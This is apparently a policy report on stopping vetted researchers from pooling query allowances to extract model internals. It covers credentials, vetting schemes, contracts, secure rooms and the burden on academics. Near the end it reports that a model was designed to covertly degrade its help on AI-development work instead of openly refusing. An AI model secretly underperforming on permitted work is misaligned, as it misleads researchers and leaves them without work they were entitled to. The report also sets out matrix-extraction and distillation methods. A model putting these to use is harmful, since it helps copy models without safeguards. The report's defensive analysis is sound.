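Anthropic describes its tiers in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Organisations attest to some of the controls themselves, including the staff background checks. Anthropic accepts one application per organisation, but it counts a company's accounts for the Claude app and the developer console as separate organisations that must each apply. If a research service counted organisations the same way, some universities would get two allowances.

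Anthropic also limits each organisation on the Red Team tier to 75 seats in the developer console. If an organisation exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within it. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* leaves more of the monitoring to the customer, which must track its employees' access and use.

A physical security key is the best protection here against stolen logins. The key holds a secret number that never leaves the device. When the user signs in, the website sends a random challenge, and the key signs it with the secret number. The signature is valid only for that website's address, so an intruder who sets up a fake login page cannot reuse it on the real site. OpenAI accepts only keys whose secret the owner cannot copy or back up, and it checks each key's model when the user registers it. Existing individual members had until 1 October 2026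 to comply, a month later than the deadline given in Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Even so, the key shows only that someone has the device. Its owner can lend it to a colleague, or sign in and let the colleague take over the keyboard.

Researchers would probably use a program to collect thousands of activations. Programs typically identify themselves with an API key, a string of characters that is easy to copy. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace these keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting them on that tier. In September, Anthropic described a stolen key that was misused for three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut that to a week at most. OpenAI accepts developers' requests to its GPT-6 Cyber model only from approved network addresses.

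### Customer-identification law

AI companies chose most of these checks themselves, but governments have also tried to make technology companies identify their customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and collect details such as names, addresses, payment methods and IP addresses. The proposal was based on an executive order that Donald Trump signed in January 2021. The department had not issued a final rule when Joe Biden left office in January 2025.

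The proposal covered cloud services on which customers run software they choose, so it probably would not have applied to a service that only returned activations from the developer's own model. It would also have let a customer hold several accounts, as long as the company had identified the person behind each one.

China has gone further with its rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images and sound), which took effect in January 2023. Providers must verify users' real identities, for example with a phone or identity-card number, before letting them publish through the service. Like the American proposal, the rules make users easier to trace but do not limit each user to one account.

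### Three anonymous uses a day

Checking identity once does not mean that the developer has to attach a name to every later request. Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006), in *How to Win the Clone Wars*, designed a credential that limits how often people use a service without revealing who they are, unless they exceed the limit. It works in four steps:

1. The user and the issuer together create a random secret, called a seed, that only the user knows. The issuer signs the seed and the user's private key without seeing either.
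2. For each use, the user's computer puts the seed, the current period and a counter into a function whose results look random. The result is a one-time serial number.
3. The user sends the serial number with a zero-knowledge proof that it comes from a signed seed, the right period and an allowed counter. The proof reveals nothing else.
4. The service looks for the serial number in its list of past uses.

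The serial number is F_s(0, t, j), where F is the function, s is the seed, t is the period, j is the counter, and the zero marks the result as a serial number. With a limit of three uses a day, j can only be 0, 1 or 2. The same inputs always give the same result, so anyone who tries a fourth use that day has to repeat a serial number.

To identify that person, the system attaches a tag to each use. The tag combines the user's identity number with a secret mask, F_s(1, t, j), and a random number R that the service picks afresh each time. With ordinary arithmetic in place of the real cryptography, the formula is

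tag = identity + R × mask

Suppose a researcher's identity number is 42. The service sees the serial numbers, its own values of R and the final tags, but not the 42, the counters or the masks.

| Use | Counter | Serial number | R | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, first | 0 | 7302 | 3 | 42 + 3 × 17 = 93 |
| Monday, second | 1 | 1958 | 5 | 42 + 5 × 29 = 187 |
| Monday, third | 2 | 6641 | 2 | 42 + 2 × 11 = 64 |
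| Monday, fourth | 0 again | 7302 | 8 | 42 + 8 × 17 = 178 |
| Tuesday, first | 0 | 4087 | 6 | 42 + 6 × 23 = 180 |

After the first use, the service has only one equation with two unknowns, identity + 3 × mask = 93. The second and third uses don't help, because each has a new mask. But the fourth has the same serial number as the first and therefore the same mask, so identity + 8 × mask = 178. Subtracting the first equation from this one gives 5 × mask = 85, so the mask is 17 and the identity number is 42. If the researcher had stopped after three uses, the service could not have linked any of them, and the researcher would have had three new uses on Tuesday.

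The real scheme hides the identity with powers of very large numbers, so nobody can find it by trial and error. To show one token, the user's computer performs 35 exponentiations, some with several bases at once. An earlier scheme by Ivan Damgård and others needed about 1,400 to limit a cheater's chance of success to one in a million, and it allowed only one use per period.

Honest users can repeat a serial number by accident, for example if a device resets and loses its record of which numbers it has used. One version of the scheme therefore tolerates a fixed number of repeats before it identifies the user. Another version lets the issuer trace all of a violator's uses, past and future.

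Everyone also has to agree on the label for each period. A user who could choose between two labels for Monday would get six uses that day instead of three. If the service used Monday's label again on Tuesday, honest users would repeat their serial numbers and reveal their identities.

A developer could adapt this to activations, although Camenisch and colleagues had road sensors and online games in mind. A limit of three uses a day would slow a patient collector but not stop one, since it allows 1,095 uses a year. To set a total query budget, the developer could treat the model's whole lifetime as one period and allow each researcher 1,000 uses. Cloud companies offering the same model would need to share a list of spent serial numbers. If they compared lists only once a month, they could identify someone who had spent the same tokens at several companies, but only after that person had received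 the answers.

The limit applies to each credential, not each person, so someone with nine credentials gets 27 uses a day without repeating a serial number. The issuer therefore has to make sure that each person gets only one credential.

### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, propose a credential with that rule built in. Each issuer would give each person at most one personhood credential, which proves only that its holder is a real person. A state could, for example, offer one to everyone with a tax number. People would have to do something in the physical world to get one, such as appearing in person or showing a passport, and cryptography would prevent forgery. Credentials would expire or require regular checks to make them harder to pass on.

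A credential holder has a different pseudonym at each service but keeps the same one when returning to a service. The service can therefore refuse a second account and keep out someone it has banned. That would remove the advantage that people who copy text models get from replacing banned accounts. Services cannot match their users' pseudonyms with each other's, even if they cooperate with the issuer.

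However, Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist, so that no single government or company controls who counts as a person online. If a developer accepted credentials from three issuers and could not tell which belonged to the same person, one person could get a credential from each, open three accounts and collect 3,000 pairs. Three people could then solve for a matrix with 8,192 inputs, instead of the nine needed with one account each. Accepting only one issuer would prevent this but shut out researchers who cannot use it.

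### Tokens under development

Engineers have been trying to turn these ideas into internet standards. Privacy Pass, an existing standard, lets a user prove to a website that they have already passed a check elsewhere. Its basic tokens work once each, and the user has to request each one separately. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a credential called ARC that a user can present a fixed number of times. The server cannot connect these uses with each other or with the original request for the credential. A user who goes over the limit has to repeat a hidden counter, which produces a tag that matches an earlier one. The match reveals that both uses came from the same credential but, unlike in the 2006 scheme, not who made them. The server can therefore refuse the extra request but cannot punish the user by name.

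The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes these standards, stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026. According to the published history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the working group could not find an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers. A server could store today's requests and link them once it has a quantum computer. Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, notes that basic Privacy Pass tokens do not have this weakness. A quantum computer could forge new tokens but could not link old ones to the people who requested them.

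Another proposal replaces the fixed number of uses with a balance of credits. Schlesinger and Meunier, of Google and Cloudflare, set out a draft standard for issuing and spending these credits in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2026). In Cloudflare's *ACT Demo*, a user requests credits and spends them as needed, while the server cannot tell whose they are. Credits would suit activations better than a count of requests, because one request might return a single vector and another a thousand. *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, proposes a similar system for paid access to language models, so that people need not link every prompt to an email address or bank card.

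### Anonymity and behavioural monitoring

A developer that cannot tell which requests come from the same person loses most of its ways to find colluders. Anonymous credentials can limit or block a malicious user without identifying anyone, as Cloudflare points out in *Anonymous credentials* (2025). But the IETF's draft standard *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) warns that controls requiring the abuser's identity are incompatible with anonymous access. It also says its design does not support auditing a client's behaviour.

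These positions are compatible. Cryptography can enforce a rule stated exactly in advance, such as three uses a day, but not a rule against behaving like a colluder, because a monitor has to judge that from a pattern of requests.

With unlinkable tokens, Khilar's monitor would have no accounts to profile, because a colluder's 33 queries a week would look like single queries from 33 different users. The developer could not give each user a consistent secret rotation either, because it would have to recognise the user to apply the right one. A global ledger and the test by Liu and colleagues would still work, because neither depends on knowing who sent a request.

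As a compromise, each researcher could always appear under the same pseudonym, which would let the developer monitor the account and limit its lifetime total without knowing the person's name. But the developer would not know that two pseudonyms belong to the same laboratory, so it could not enforce a limit on the whole team. Camenisch and colleagues note that designers can add identity attributes to their credentials, and a researcher could use one to prove membership of a particular laboratory. In a programme with 36 researchers in 12 laboratories, that would narrow the researcher's identity down to about three people.

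The content of the requests may further narrow down who sent them. In a forum reply to Crapis and Buterin's *ZK API Usage Credits*, omarespejel, a former machine-learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that a server can group anonymous requests by features such as the length of the answer and the delay before it starts. The operator of a service for activations would also see which layers were requested each time. If only one of the 12 laboratories studies deception, prompts about deception will identify it.

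Anonymity would therefore give researchers in a small programme little protection and make collusion harder to detect. It makes more sense for a service with thousands of users and allowances so small that the developer is not worried about a few people pooling them.

### Real people who sell or share

Even a perfect identity check would not stop people from handing over their accounts. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where real people pass the check and then let someone else use the result. An actor who has one account and buys eight more from other researchers can collect 9,000 pairs, and the developer's records will correctly show nine different people. Lending an account within a laboratory is less harmful, because its members share one allowance.

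OpenAI and Google both forbid members of their cybersecurity programmes from sharing or selling access, but they can act on a sale only if they detect it. The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends looking for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit. That might reveal a resold chatbot subscription, but an honest researcher with 1,000 prepared prompts would also use the whole allowance on the first day. Requiring a new selfie every week might deter some sellers, because they would have to stay involved after the sale, but it would also interrupt honest users' experiments. OpenAI says it does not expect its identification measures to prevent all misuse.

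Nine researchers who pass every identity check can still pool their answers without anyone handing over an account, because the developer has verified who asked for the data but has no control over where it goes next. Strict checks would force an outsider to recruit eight real people instead of buying cheap fake accounts, but they would barely hinder nine colleagues who already work together.

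## Vetting researchers and holding institutions responsible

A developer can vet researchers as well as confirm their identities. Through vetting, it learns who employs them, what they plan to do with the data, and whom it can hold responsible if they break the rules. The best evidence on how vetting works comes from public schemes that give researchers confidential data, so applying that evidence to model internals is an inference.

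### What vetting adds to an identity check

| Question | Typical evidence | Use against pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the applicant? | Employment contract | Lets the developer count colleagues together |
| What is the project? | Study plan | Limits each team to the layers it needs |
| How will the team protect the data? | Description of storage and logins | Makes theft harder, but not deliberate sharing |
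| Who pays for the work? | Funding details, declaration of interests | May reveal one competitor behind several applications |
| Who answers for a breach? | Agreement signed by the university | Gives the university something to lose |

After approval, the developer can also check a team's requests against its study plan. If a team said it would train a probe on one layer but then requests the inputs and outputs of a matrix, the developer can ask why. But two honest teams may have good reasons to study neighbouring layers, and neither plan will show that their combined data would reveal more than either team's data alone.

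### One application, from request to expiry

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The European Commission (2025) set out the procedure in a regulation that took effect in October 2025. Suppose a team at a German university wants data from a platform whose European headquarters are in Ireland.

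1. The team applies through an EU website and names every member. Each member shows a link to a research organisation, declares independence from commercial interests and promises to publish the results free of charge. The team also discloses its funding and explains why it needs the data and how it will protect them.
2. The German regulator makes an initial assessment, but the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, takes the decision, normally within 80 working days.
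3. If the answer is yes, the Irish regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request" that fixes the method of access and its start and end dates.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets.
5. The platform opens access and notifies the regulator within three working days.
6. On the end date, the platform closes access and again notifies the regulator.

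The approval covers one team and one project. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), researchers need a new application to add a member, get more time or use the same data for a second project. They may not share the data with anyone not covered by their application, including peer reviewers.

That is the clearest rule against pooling in any of the schemes discussed here, but it has gaps. Coimisiún na Meán sets no express limit on the number of applications per researcher, and one person may belong to several teams. The regulator judges whether each request is necessary and proportionate, but the listed criteria don't require it to assess what all the approved teams could learn together. It publishes a summary of every approved request. A similar register of approved requests for activations would help a developer spot teams with matching layers, though it would also help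 those teams find each other.

Expiry does not necessarily remove the data either. A team that worked in a secure environment never had a copy, but if it downloaded files, the platform cannot demand their deletion unless the reasoned request included that condition. A developer that lets researchers download activations would have to make deletion a condition of the original approval.

*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to the services covered by Article 40 in August 2026. A researcher could now try to request activations through a regulator. OpenAI could object that it does not store them, or that sharing them would expose trade secrets. Under the regulation, commercial considerations are a reason to change the method of access, not to refuse it automatically, but the regulation was written with platform data such as posts and recommendations in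 mind.

### Four public schemes

Britain accredits the researcher, the project and the organisation that holds the data. The UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017*, a consultation on changing the accreditation criteria, which closed on 23 October 2026, says everyone who processes or uses the data must be accredited. Researchers take a course in handling confidential data, and three members of a national panel, at least one of them independent, consider each project. Most researchers then work in the Secure Research Service run by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Unlike the EU scheme, Britain's lets a team ask to add people or extend an existing project, according to ADR UK's *Introducing the Project Accreditation Service for the Secure Research Service at ONS*.

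The US Census Bureau runs Federal Statistical Research Data Centers with universities and other partners. Researchers pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. They use government computers to analyse records about people and businesses, and officials review any results before releasing them.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets approved researchers download genetic data from its database dbGaP to their own institution's systems or an approved cloud service. A senior researcher applies, and an official with authority to bind the institution also signs. An NIH committee then checks that the project fits what the DNA donors consented to. Approval lasts a year and can be renewed.

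| Scheme | Who decides | What they check | Who answers for a breach | What researchers may share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU vetted researchers | Regulator in the platform's home country | Affiliation, independence, funding, need, security | Researchers can lose access, and privacy law can also reach the institution | Results, but no data outside the application |
| UK accredited researchers | National accreditation panel | Training, public benefit, secure setting | Researcher (up to two years in prison), and the institution under its access agreement | Results that staff have cleared |
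| US research data centers | The agency that owns the data | Background, need for the data, disclosure risk | Researcher (up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine) | Results that officials have cleared |
| dbGaP | NIH committee | Seniority, participants' consent, security | Researcher and university, which can both lose access | Results, and data within an approved collaboration |

dbGaP is the only one of the four that lets different institutions exchange the underlying data as a normal part of a project. Each university in a declared collaboration needs its own approval, after which the partners may send the data to each other. This works because NIH does not ration the data. A partner could have downloaded the same files anyway. With activations, the same permission would let nine universities combine nine allowances, unless the developer charged the whole collaboration to one budget.

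The four schemes control which researchers receive data and what they can take out, but none limits each researcher to a fixed quantity. Their record therefore provides little evidence about whether researchers could get around such a cap.

### Trusted access to frontier models

AI companies have built their own vetting programmes for work that their ordinary safeguards would block. Hurel and colleagues describe OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, which vets cybersecurity researchers before giving them more permissive models but does not cover other kinds of evaluation. Anthropic and Google have since opened cybersecurity programmes too.

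Biology programmes are more selective. In 2025 OpenAI announced access to less restricted models for vetted institutions working on biodefence and life sciences. The company said it would consider how each applicant is governed, what work it plans to do and how well it controls biological materials and computer access.

In these programmes the developer alone decides who gets access, whereas under Article 40 a regulator decides and the platform can only object. The programmes also have a different purpose, which is to keep a dangerous capability away from the wrong person, since one harmful answer may be enough to cause damage. OpenAI's and Google's bans on sharing access don't stop two members from exchanging what they learned, which security researchers are often supposed to do, for example when they report a software flaw. A programme for activations would need a separate rule about sharing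 answers.

### Controls proposed for outside evaluators

Hurel and colleagues list controls for each of their risks and say whether the developer is responsible alone or jointly with the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues draw on safeguards from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms and accounts that shut off automatically. Neither paper lists pooling between approved parties as a security risk, but some of the controls would still help against it.

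| Control | Proposed by | Effect on pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Environment that blocks exports | Hurel | Strong, if someone also checks the results that leave |
| Access only to what the task requires | Both | Fewer teams hold matching inputs and outputs |
| Destruction of data after the project | Hurel | Reduces what builds up over the years, but hard to verify |
| Review of query patterns | Hurel | Helps only if the reviewer compares accounts |
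| Ban on "distillation-style" logging | Hurel | Restricts what one evaluator collects, not exchanges between evaluators |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Charnock | Helps if other approved researchers count as outsiders |
| Splitting duties between people | Charnock | Fails if those people cooperate |
| Accounts that expire | Both | Stops new queries but leaves saved answers |
| Screening of staff | Both | Little effect on honest colleagues who share |

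The ban on distillation-style logging would be hard to apply to interpretability research. A team that builds a dictionary of features has to save large numbers of activations along with the text that produced them. Someone trying to imitate part of the model needs the same data, so the contract would have to define the offence by what the team does with it.

Splitting duties is common in finance, where one employee requests a payment and another approves it, so that theft takes two people. Giving one team a matrix's inputs and another its outputs would work the same way, but fail if the two teams shared their files.

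Charnock and colleagues come closest to the problem of pooling when they warn that an evaluator who works for several AI companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. An agreement written for that case may not cover pooling, in which several evaluators combine one developer's secrets.

### Charging the whole university

A developer can also use affiliation to apply a shared query limit to everyone at a university. Suppose 12 universities have three researchers each, and solving for a matrix requires 8,192 input–output pairs.

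| | 1,000 pairs per researcher | 1,000 pairs per university |
|---|---|---|
| Available at one university | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Gain from one more account there | 1,000 | None |
| Universities needed to solve for the matrix | 3 | 9 |

The group gains nothing by inventing a fourth researcher under the university limit. The others even have a reason to report the fake account, because it uses up pairs they could have had. Under a per-researcher limit, a colleague's extra account takes nothing from them, and they may benefit if the colleague shares the data.

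The same change makes honest colleagues compete for pairs. If three teams each want 500 pairs and the university has 1,000, the last team to ask gets none. Each team has a reason to draw its pairs early, before it knows which prompts it needs. The university can prevent this by dividing the budget among the teams, as it already does with laboratory space, but someone then has to judge which project deserves more.

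A fixed budget also treats a university with 20 researchers the same as one with a single researcher. If the developer makes the budget proportional to the number of researchers, each extra name adds pairs, and institutions again have a reason to invent people. The developer could instead set budgets by a few broad size bands, so that adding one name rarely changes the budget.

One university can also appear as several institutions, because a teaching hospital or research institute may be legally separate from the university whose staff work there. A professor may hold posts at both. The developer would have to decide which bodies to treat as one institution, and count each person's use against a single home institution's budget or against both budgets.

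Any nine of the 12 universities could still collude to recover the matrix. To prevent this through university limits alone, the developer would have to cut each university's budget to 682 pairs, so that all 12 together could collect only 8,184. This amounts to dividing one shared limit equally among the universities, and the developer would have to reduce each share whenever another university joined.

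### Why a university would police its own researchers

A university has more to lose than any one of its teams. Suppose the developer detects one case of pooling in ten, and each of the university's ten teams values its own access at 5 and the extra data from pooling at 1. If only the team that pools loses access, its expected loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 it gains, so pooling looks worthwhile. If all ten teams lose access, the university's expected loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5. The team may still be tempted, but the university has good reason to stop it.

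Holding institutions responsible can lead them to write their own rules for researchers, as two British universities have done for data from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The University of Surrey's *Security and Usage Policy for SRS Secure Suites* (2024) sets binding rules for staff who use ONS data, partly to keep the university from breaching its obligations. St George's, University of London's *Assured Remote Access to the Office for National Statistics' Policy* (2021) provides for a register of accredited researchers and makes the deputy principal for research responsible for the access contract. An AI developer could likewise ask institutions for a current list of users and a named senior person to call.

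A 2015 policy of the Administrative Data Research Network, a former UK network for research on government records, required both the researcher and the employer to acknowledge in an agreement that they understood the penalties (ADRN, 2015).

If a developer suspends a whole university because one team broke the rules, honest teams lose access too, so the university may prefer to keep quiet when it discovers a breach. The developer could reduce that temptation by suspending only the team involved when the university reports the breach itself, and the whole university when it conceals one.

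### Contracts against pooling

A contract can forbid researchers from pooling their query results, which a per-researcher limit cannot prevent. To do this, it would have to treat other approved researchers as outsiders, as the EU scheme treats people who are not part of an application. Otherwise two members of the programme might reasonably assume they can share data both are cleared to see. The contract could allow declared collaborations if the partners share one query budget.

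The ban also has to cover more than the original files. Averages over overlapping sets of prompts can reveal single activations, and a network trained on the activations may preserve much of what they contain. But a contract that banned sharing anything derived from the data would prevent researchers from publishing their results. A workable version might let researchers publish probes and statistical results freely, and require approval for averages, dictionaries and networks trained on the activations.

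Enforcement is the weak point, because the developer may learn of pooling only if marked data surfaces or someone reports it. It would then struggle to prove how much harm a thousand leaked pairs had done, since they may be worthless without seven thousand more. Suspending access is easier than winning damages, and a contract can specify when the developer will do so.

The contract also binds only the people and institutions that sign it. When LLaMA leaked, people who had not signed any agreement could download the weights. A student who joins an approved project should therefore sign personally, and the duty of confidentiality should continue after the student leaves.

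Public schemes are backed by stronger penalties. Under British and American law, researchers can go to prison for disclosing confidential records, but an AI company would mostly have to rely on contract and trade-secret law. Public bodies can also apply a sanction across institutions. ONS says that when it suspects a breach, it may pass a researcher's details to others involved in the investigation or sanction, including other accredited data centres. By contrast, a researcher banned by one AI developer could still apply to another, unless the companies share the evidence.

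Punishment must be fair enough that honest researchers will still sign up. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a regulator can end a researcher's access after an investigation but must let the researcher respond first. The chance to respond matters for access to activations because two laboratories that run the same benchmark can look like they are colluding.

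### Secure rooms and output review

The developer relies less on promises if researchers never receive the activations. In a secure environment, they run their analysis on a computer that the developer or a trusted third party controls, and take away only the results. The EU regulation requires the operator of such an environment to give each researcher a unique login, restrict access to the approved data and keep identifiable logs.

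The computer that researchers use can be kept in a locked room. Britain has a network of small secure rooms called SafePods, mainly at universities and research institutions, which accredited researchers can book. ONS also signs agreements with organisations so that their researchers can connect from elsewhere. Rooms like these could let a developer admit researchers from many universities without bringing them all to its offices.

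Such a room makes copying by hand very slow. A thousand pairs from a matrix with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs contain 16.4 million numbers. Someone who wrote down one number every second would need about 190 days of nonstop writing. A camera would be faster, so the rules would have to ban phones, which is much harder to enforce when researchers connect from home.

Researchers still have to take results out, and the reviewer has to decide which are safe to release. A size limit would catch a copy of the matrix, which would contain 67 million numbers, but it can't distinguish a probe from a single activation because the two are typically the same length. The safest check for a probe is to rerun the researcher's code and confirm that it produces the same probe.

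Even an imperfect review makes pooling much harder. Suppose each project may take out 20 lists of numbers and a dishonest team passes off activations as results every time. The 8,192 pairs contain 16,384 lists, so the colluders would need 820 projects instead of nine accounts. But people who can solve for the matrix inside the room don't need to take the pairs out, so the developer would still have to cap what each workspace can hold and keep the workspaces separate.

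Reviewers also have to compare results with each other, because differencing can expose an activation even when two universities each export only an average. The US research data centers already check for this problem by asking researchers to identify "implicit samples", the small groups that someone could isolate by subtracting one published sample from another. For activations, the reviewer would need a record of every result that any university had exported.

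Reviewers can also be wrong about what is safe. NIH used to publish summary statistics from genetic studies openly, because each figure was an average over many people. In 2008 geneticists showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could use these statistics to work out whether that person had taken part in a study. NIH moved the statistics behind controlled access, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. Ten years later it judged the risk low enough to reopen most of the statistics.

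## What the checks cost academic research

Safeguards against pooling also burden researchers who never intended to pool. The evidence for this comes from people who sought data from online platforms or text from AI models, so we can only infer that the same is true for activations. Despite this burden, a slow access programme may be better than none. Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) and found that some had dropped whole lines of work because they could not get suitable models.

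### Waiting for a decision

The EU's application website for vetted researchers opened on 28 October 2025, and one team applied that day for data from TikTok. The Irish regulator answered 114 days later, on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of seven criteria, the team reports in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Among other things, the team had not proved its status as vetted researchers or said enough about its independence from commercial interests. Two of its members had taken part in an earlier pilot where the procedure was discussed thoroughly, so they were better prepared than most applicants would be.

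If the team reapplied and the regulator took equally long, the second answer would come about seven and a half months after the first application. Even after approval, a platform can request changes, which can take up to 30 days according to Tech Policy Press, and it can also request mediation.

Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026, and none had yet obtained data. The European Commission official who gave these figures said the process was improving as guidance and peer support developed. Later applicants may wait less, since these figures cover the scheme's first seven months.

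AI companies answer faster. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined six developers' programmes for giving researchers cheaper access to text models. The first two rows of the table show its findings. The targets for cybersecurity access come from Anthropic.

| Route | Who decides | Time to a decision |
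|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, subsidised text access (2024) | Developer | About four weeks |
| OpenAI, subsidised text access (2024) | Developer | Four to six weeks |
| Anthropic Defense Access (2026) | Developer | Target of two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access (2026) | Developer | Target of two weeks, currently longer |
| EU vetted researchers (2025–26) | Regulator | Up to 80 working days, about 16 weeks |

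The EU scheme can force a company to hand over data about its users, so some of the extra time goes on legal checks that a seller of text access does not need. But a 16-week wait takes up more than half of a six-month student project, and a newer version of the model can come out before the wait ends. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had a successor, Fable 5.1, by October.

### Who can apply

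Vetted researchers must belong to a research institution, according to the European Commission. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that access is in principle open to qualifying researchers anywhere. The definition excludes independent researchers, even those in Europe. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that definitions like this can also exclude people at organisations that combine research with advocacy, as is common among those who study AI's effects on society.

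AI companies also exclude people by country. Anthropic, citing national security, does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The rule depends on an institution's location rather than a researcher's nationality. It is easy to enforce, but it excludes a Chinese university's linguists along with military laboratories.

Independent researchers can join Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, but only on its lowest tier. Universities may apply for higher tiers, but the Red Team tier has separate evidence requirements for companies' in-house security teams, testing firms and government teams, and none for academic groups. A university laboratory might have to qualify as an in-house team by showing something like a security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for a year.

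Small universities find the paperwork hardest. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), written by researchers who had worked on EU data access, concludes that significant barriers remain. According to a published summary of the paper, early-career and poorly funded researchers need data access to win grants, but they need money to pursue that access. Regulators and university data-protection officers also use different vocabulary from researchers and platforms, which delays first requests.

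Suppose a university needs 80 hours of staff time for its first application and 10 hours for each later one, because it can reuse most of the documents. A university with 20 projects would average 13.5 hours per project, while one with a single project would need 80. If ten small universities with one project each shared a compliance office, their applications would take 170 hours in total instead of 800.

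The consortium's savings come from sharing documents and staff, so each of the ten universities could keep its own budget and sign its own agreement. The developer's limit on all researchers combined would still apply. A developer worried that universities with a shared office would also share data might give all ten a single budget, and if that were 1,000 pairs, each would have only 100.

### When the developer chooses its critics

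Harrington and Vermeulen concluded that companies can use their control over access to prioritise research that matches their own agenda or poses less of a commercial threat. Anthropic and Inflection, for example, brought in outside experts before release mainly in fields they already considered priorities, such as biosecurity. Researchers who tested whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material lost several paid accounts without a refund.

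Developers keep control over access because they want to prevent leaks about what an unreleased model can do, and because they can't distinguish a safety researcher's attempts to make a model misbehave from a criminal's. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer refused a particular request because of these concerns or to avoid criticism.

Researchers' access to platform data can depend heavily on the company. To study public posts under Article 40, they apply directly to the platform. X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters, according to conference notes by Bruns, a media scholar. The two companies may receive different kinds of application, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some platforms also ask applicants for information well beyond what the law requires.

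Harrington and Vermeulen recommend an access programme run by an independent body. The EU already has one for non-public data. An independent body has the advantage of having no product to protect, but the TikTok case shows that it can be slow and strict too.

An independent panel would need the developer's help to review requests for activations, because only the developer knows which layers other teams have already received. The panel could choose the researchers and judge their studies, while the developer would see only the layers and number of vectors requested. The developer could object on security grounds, but it would have to do so before learning whether the study was likely to embarrass it.

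### Tighter checks and blocked requests in 2026

In February, Anthropic announced stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, but it did not describe the new checks or estimate how many honest applicants they would affect. Across all users, by its own count, it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. In those later six months it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. This ratio can't be used to estimate how many bans were wrong, because honest users are more likely to appeal than people who run fake accounts. The figures also do not separate academics from other users, or distillation from other reasons for a ban.

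Some restrictions in 2026 were invisible to the people they affected. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it disclosed in the system card that the model would give less effective help with developing advanced language models. According to the passage quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*, the model might alter prompts or its own internal processing instead of refusing. A researcher measuring how well Fable 5 could design a training system might have recorded a poor score without knowing that Anthropic's restriction had caused it.

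Anthropic apologised within days, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). It explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses. Hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic now considered hiding them the wrong trade-off and said it would visibly pass flagged requests to an older model. The same objection applies to activations, because an honest team could publish false results if a developer secretly added noise to a suspicious account's answers.

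Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new defences cut the data taken by distillers by about 90% to 99%. Anthropic argues that copied models reach the market without adequate safeguards and could cause serious harm in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), written for a Chinese news site, reports that in Anthropic's tests a copy trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries.

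One new defence is a filter that blocks attempts to extract this reasoning. According to 许, it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. Accounts with repeated attempts face tighter limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by filters with error rates that low. Anthropic acknowledged that this affects some legitimate users. It also said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who had been paying for trillions of tokens.

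The charges apply to three kinds of request listed in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*: those that could help with biological harm, with building competing AI models, or with extracting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic warns there that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the second category. A blocked request counts against the user's rate limit even if it is free.

If the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless prompts, it would block about ten of the 10,000 that a researcher might send. But errors may be much more common in some fields than in others. Suppose one in every 2,000 harmless prompts comes from researchers who study models' reasoning. If the filter blocked all of their prompts and no other harmless ones, its overall error rate would be only 0.05%. Developers should therefore publish the error rate for research accounts separately.

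Blocked requests can also distort results. If a test has 1,000 questions and the filter blocks 50 about AI training, the remaining 950 no longer represent the whole subject. Researchers can have another model answer the blocked questions, but then the score combines answers from two models. Anthropic's interface reports which model answered, so a careful team can separate their results.

### The safe-harbour proposal

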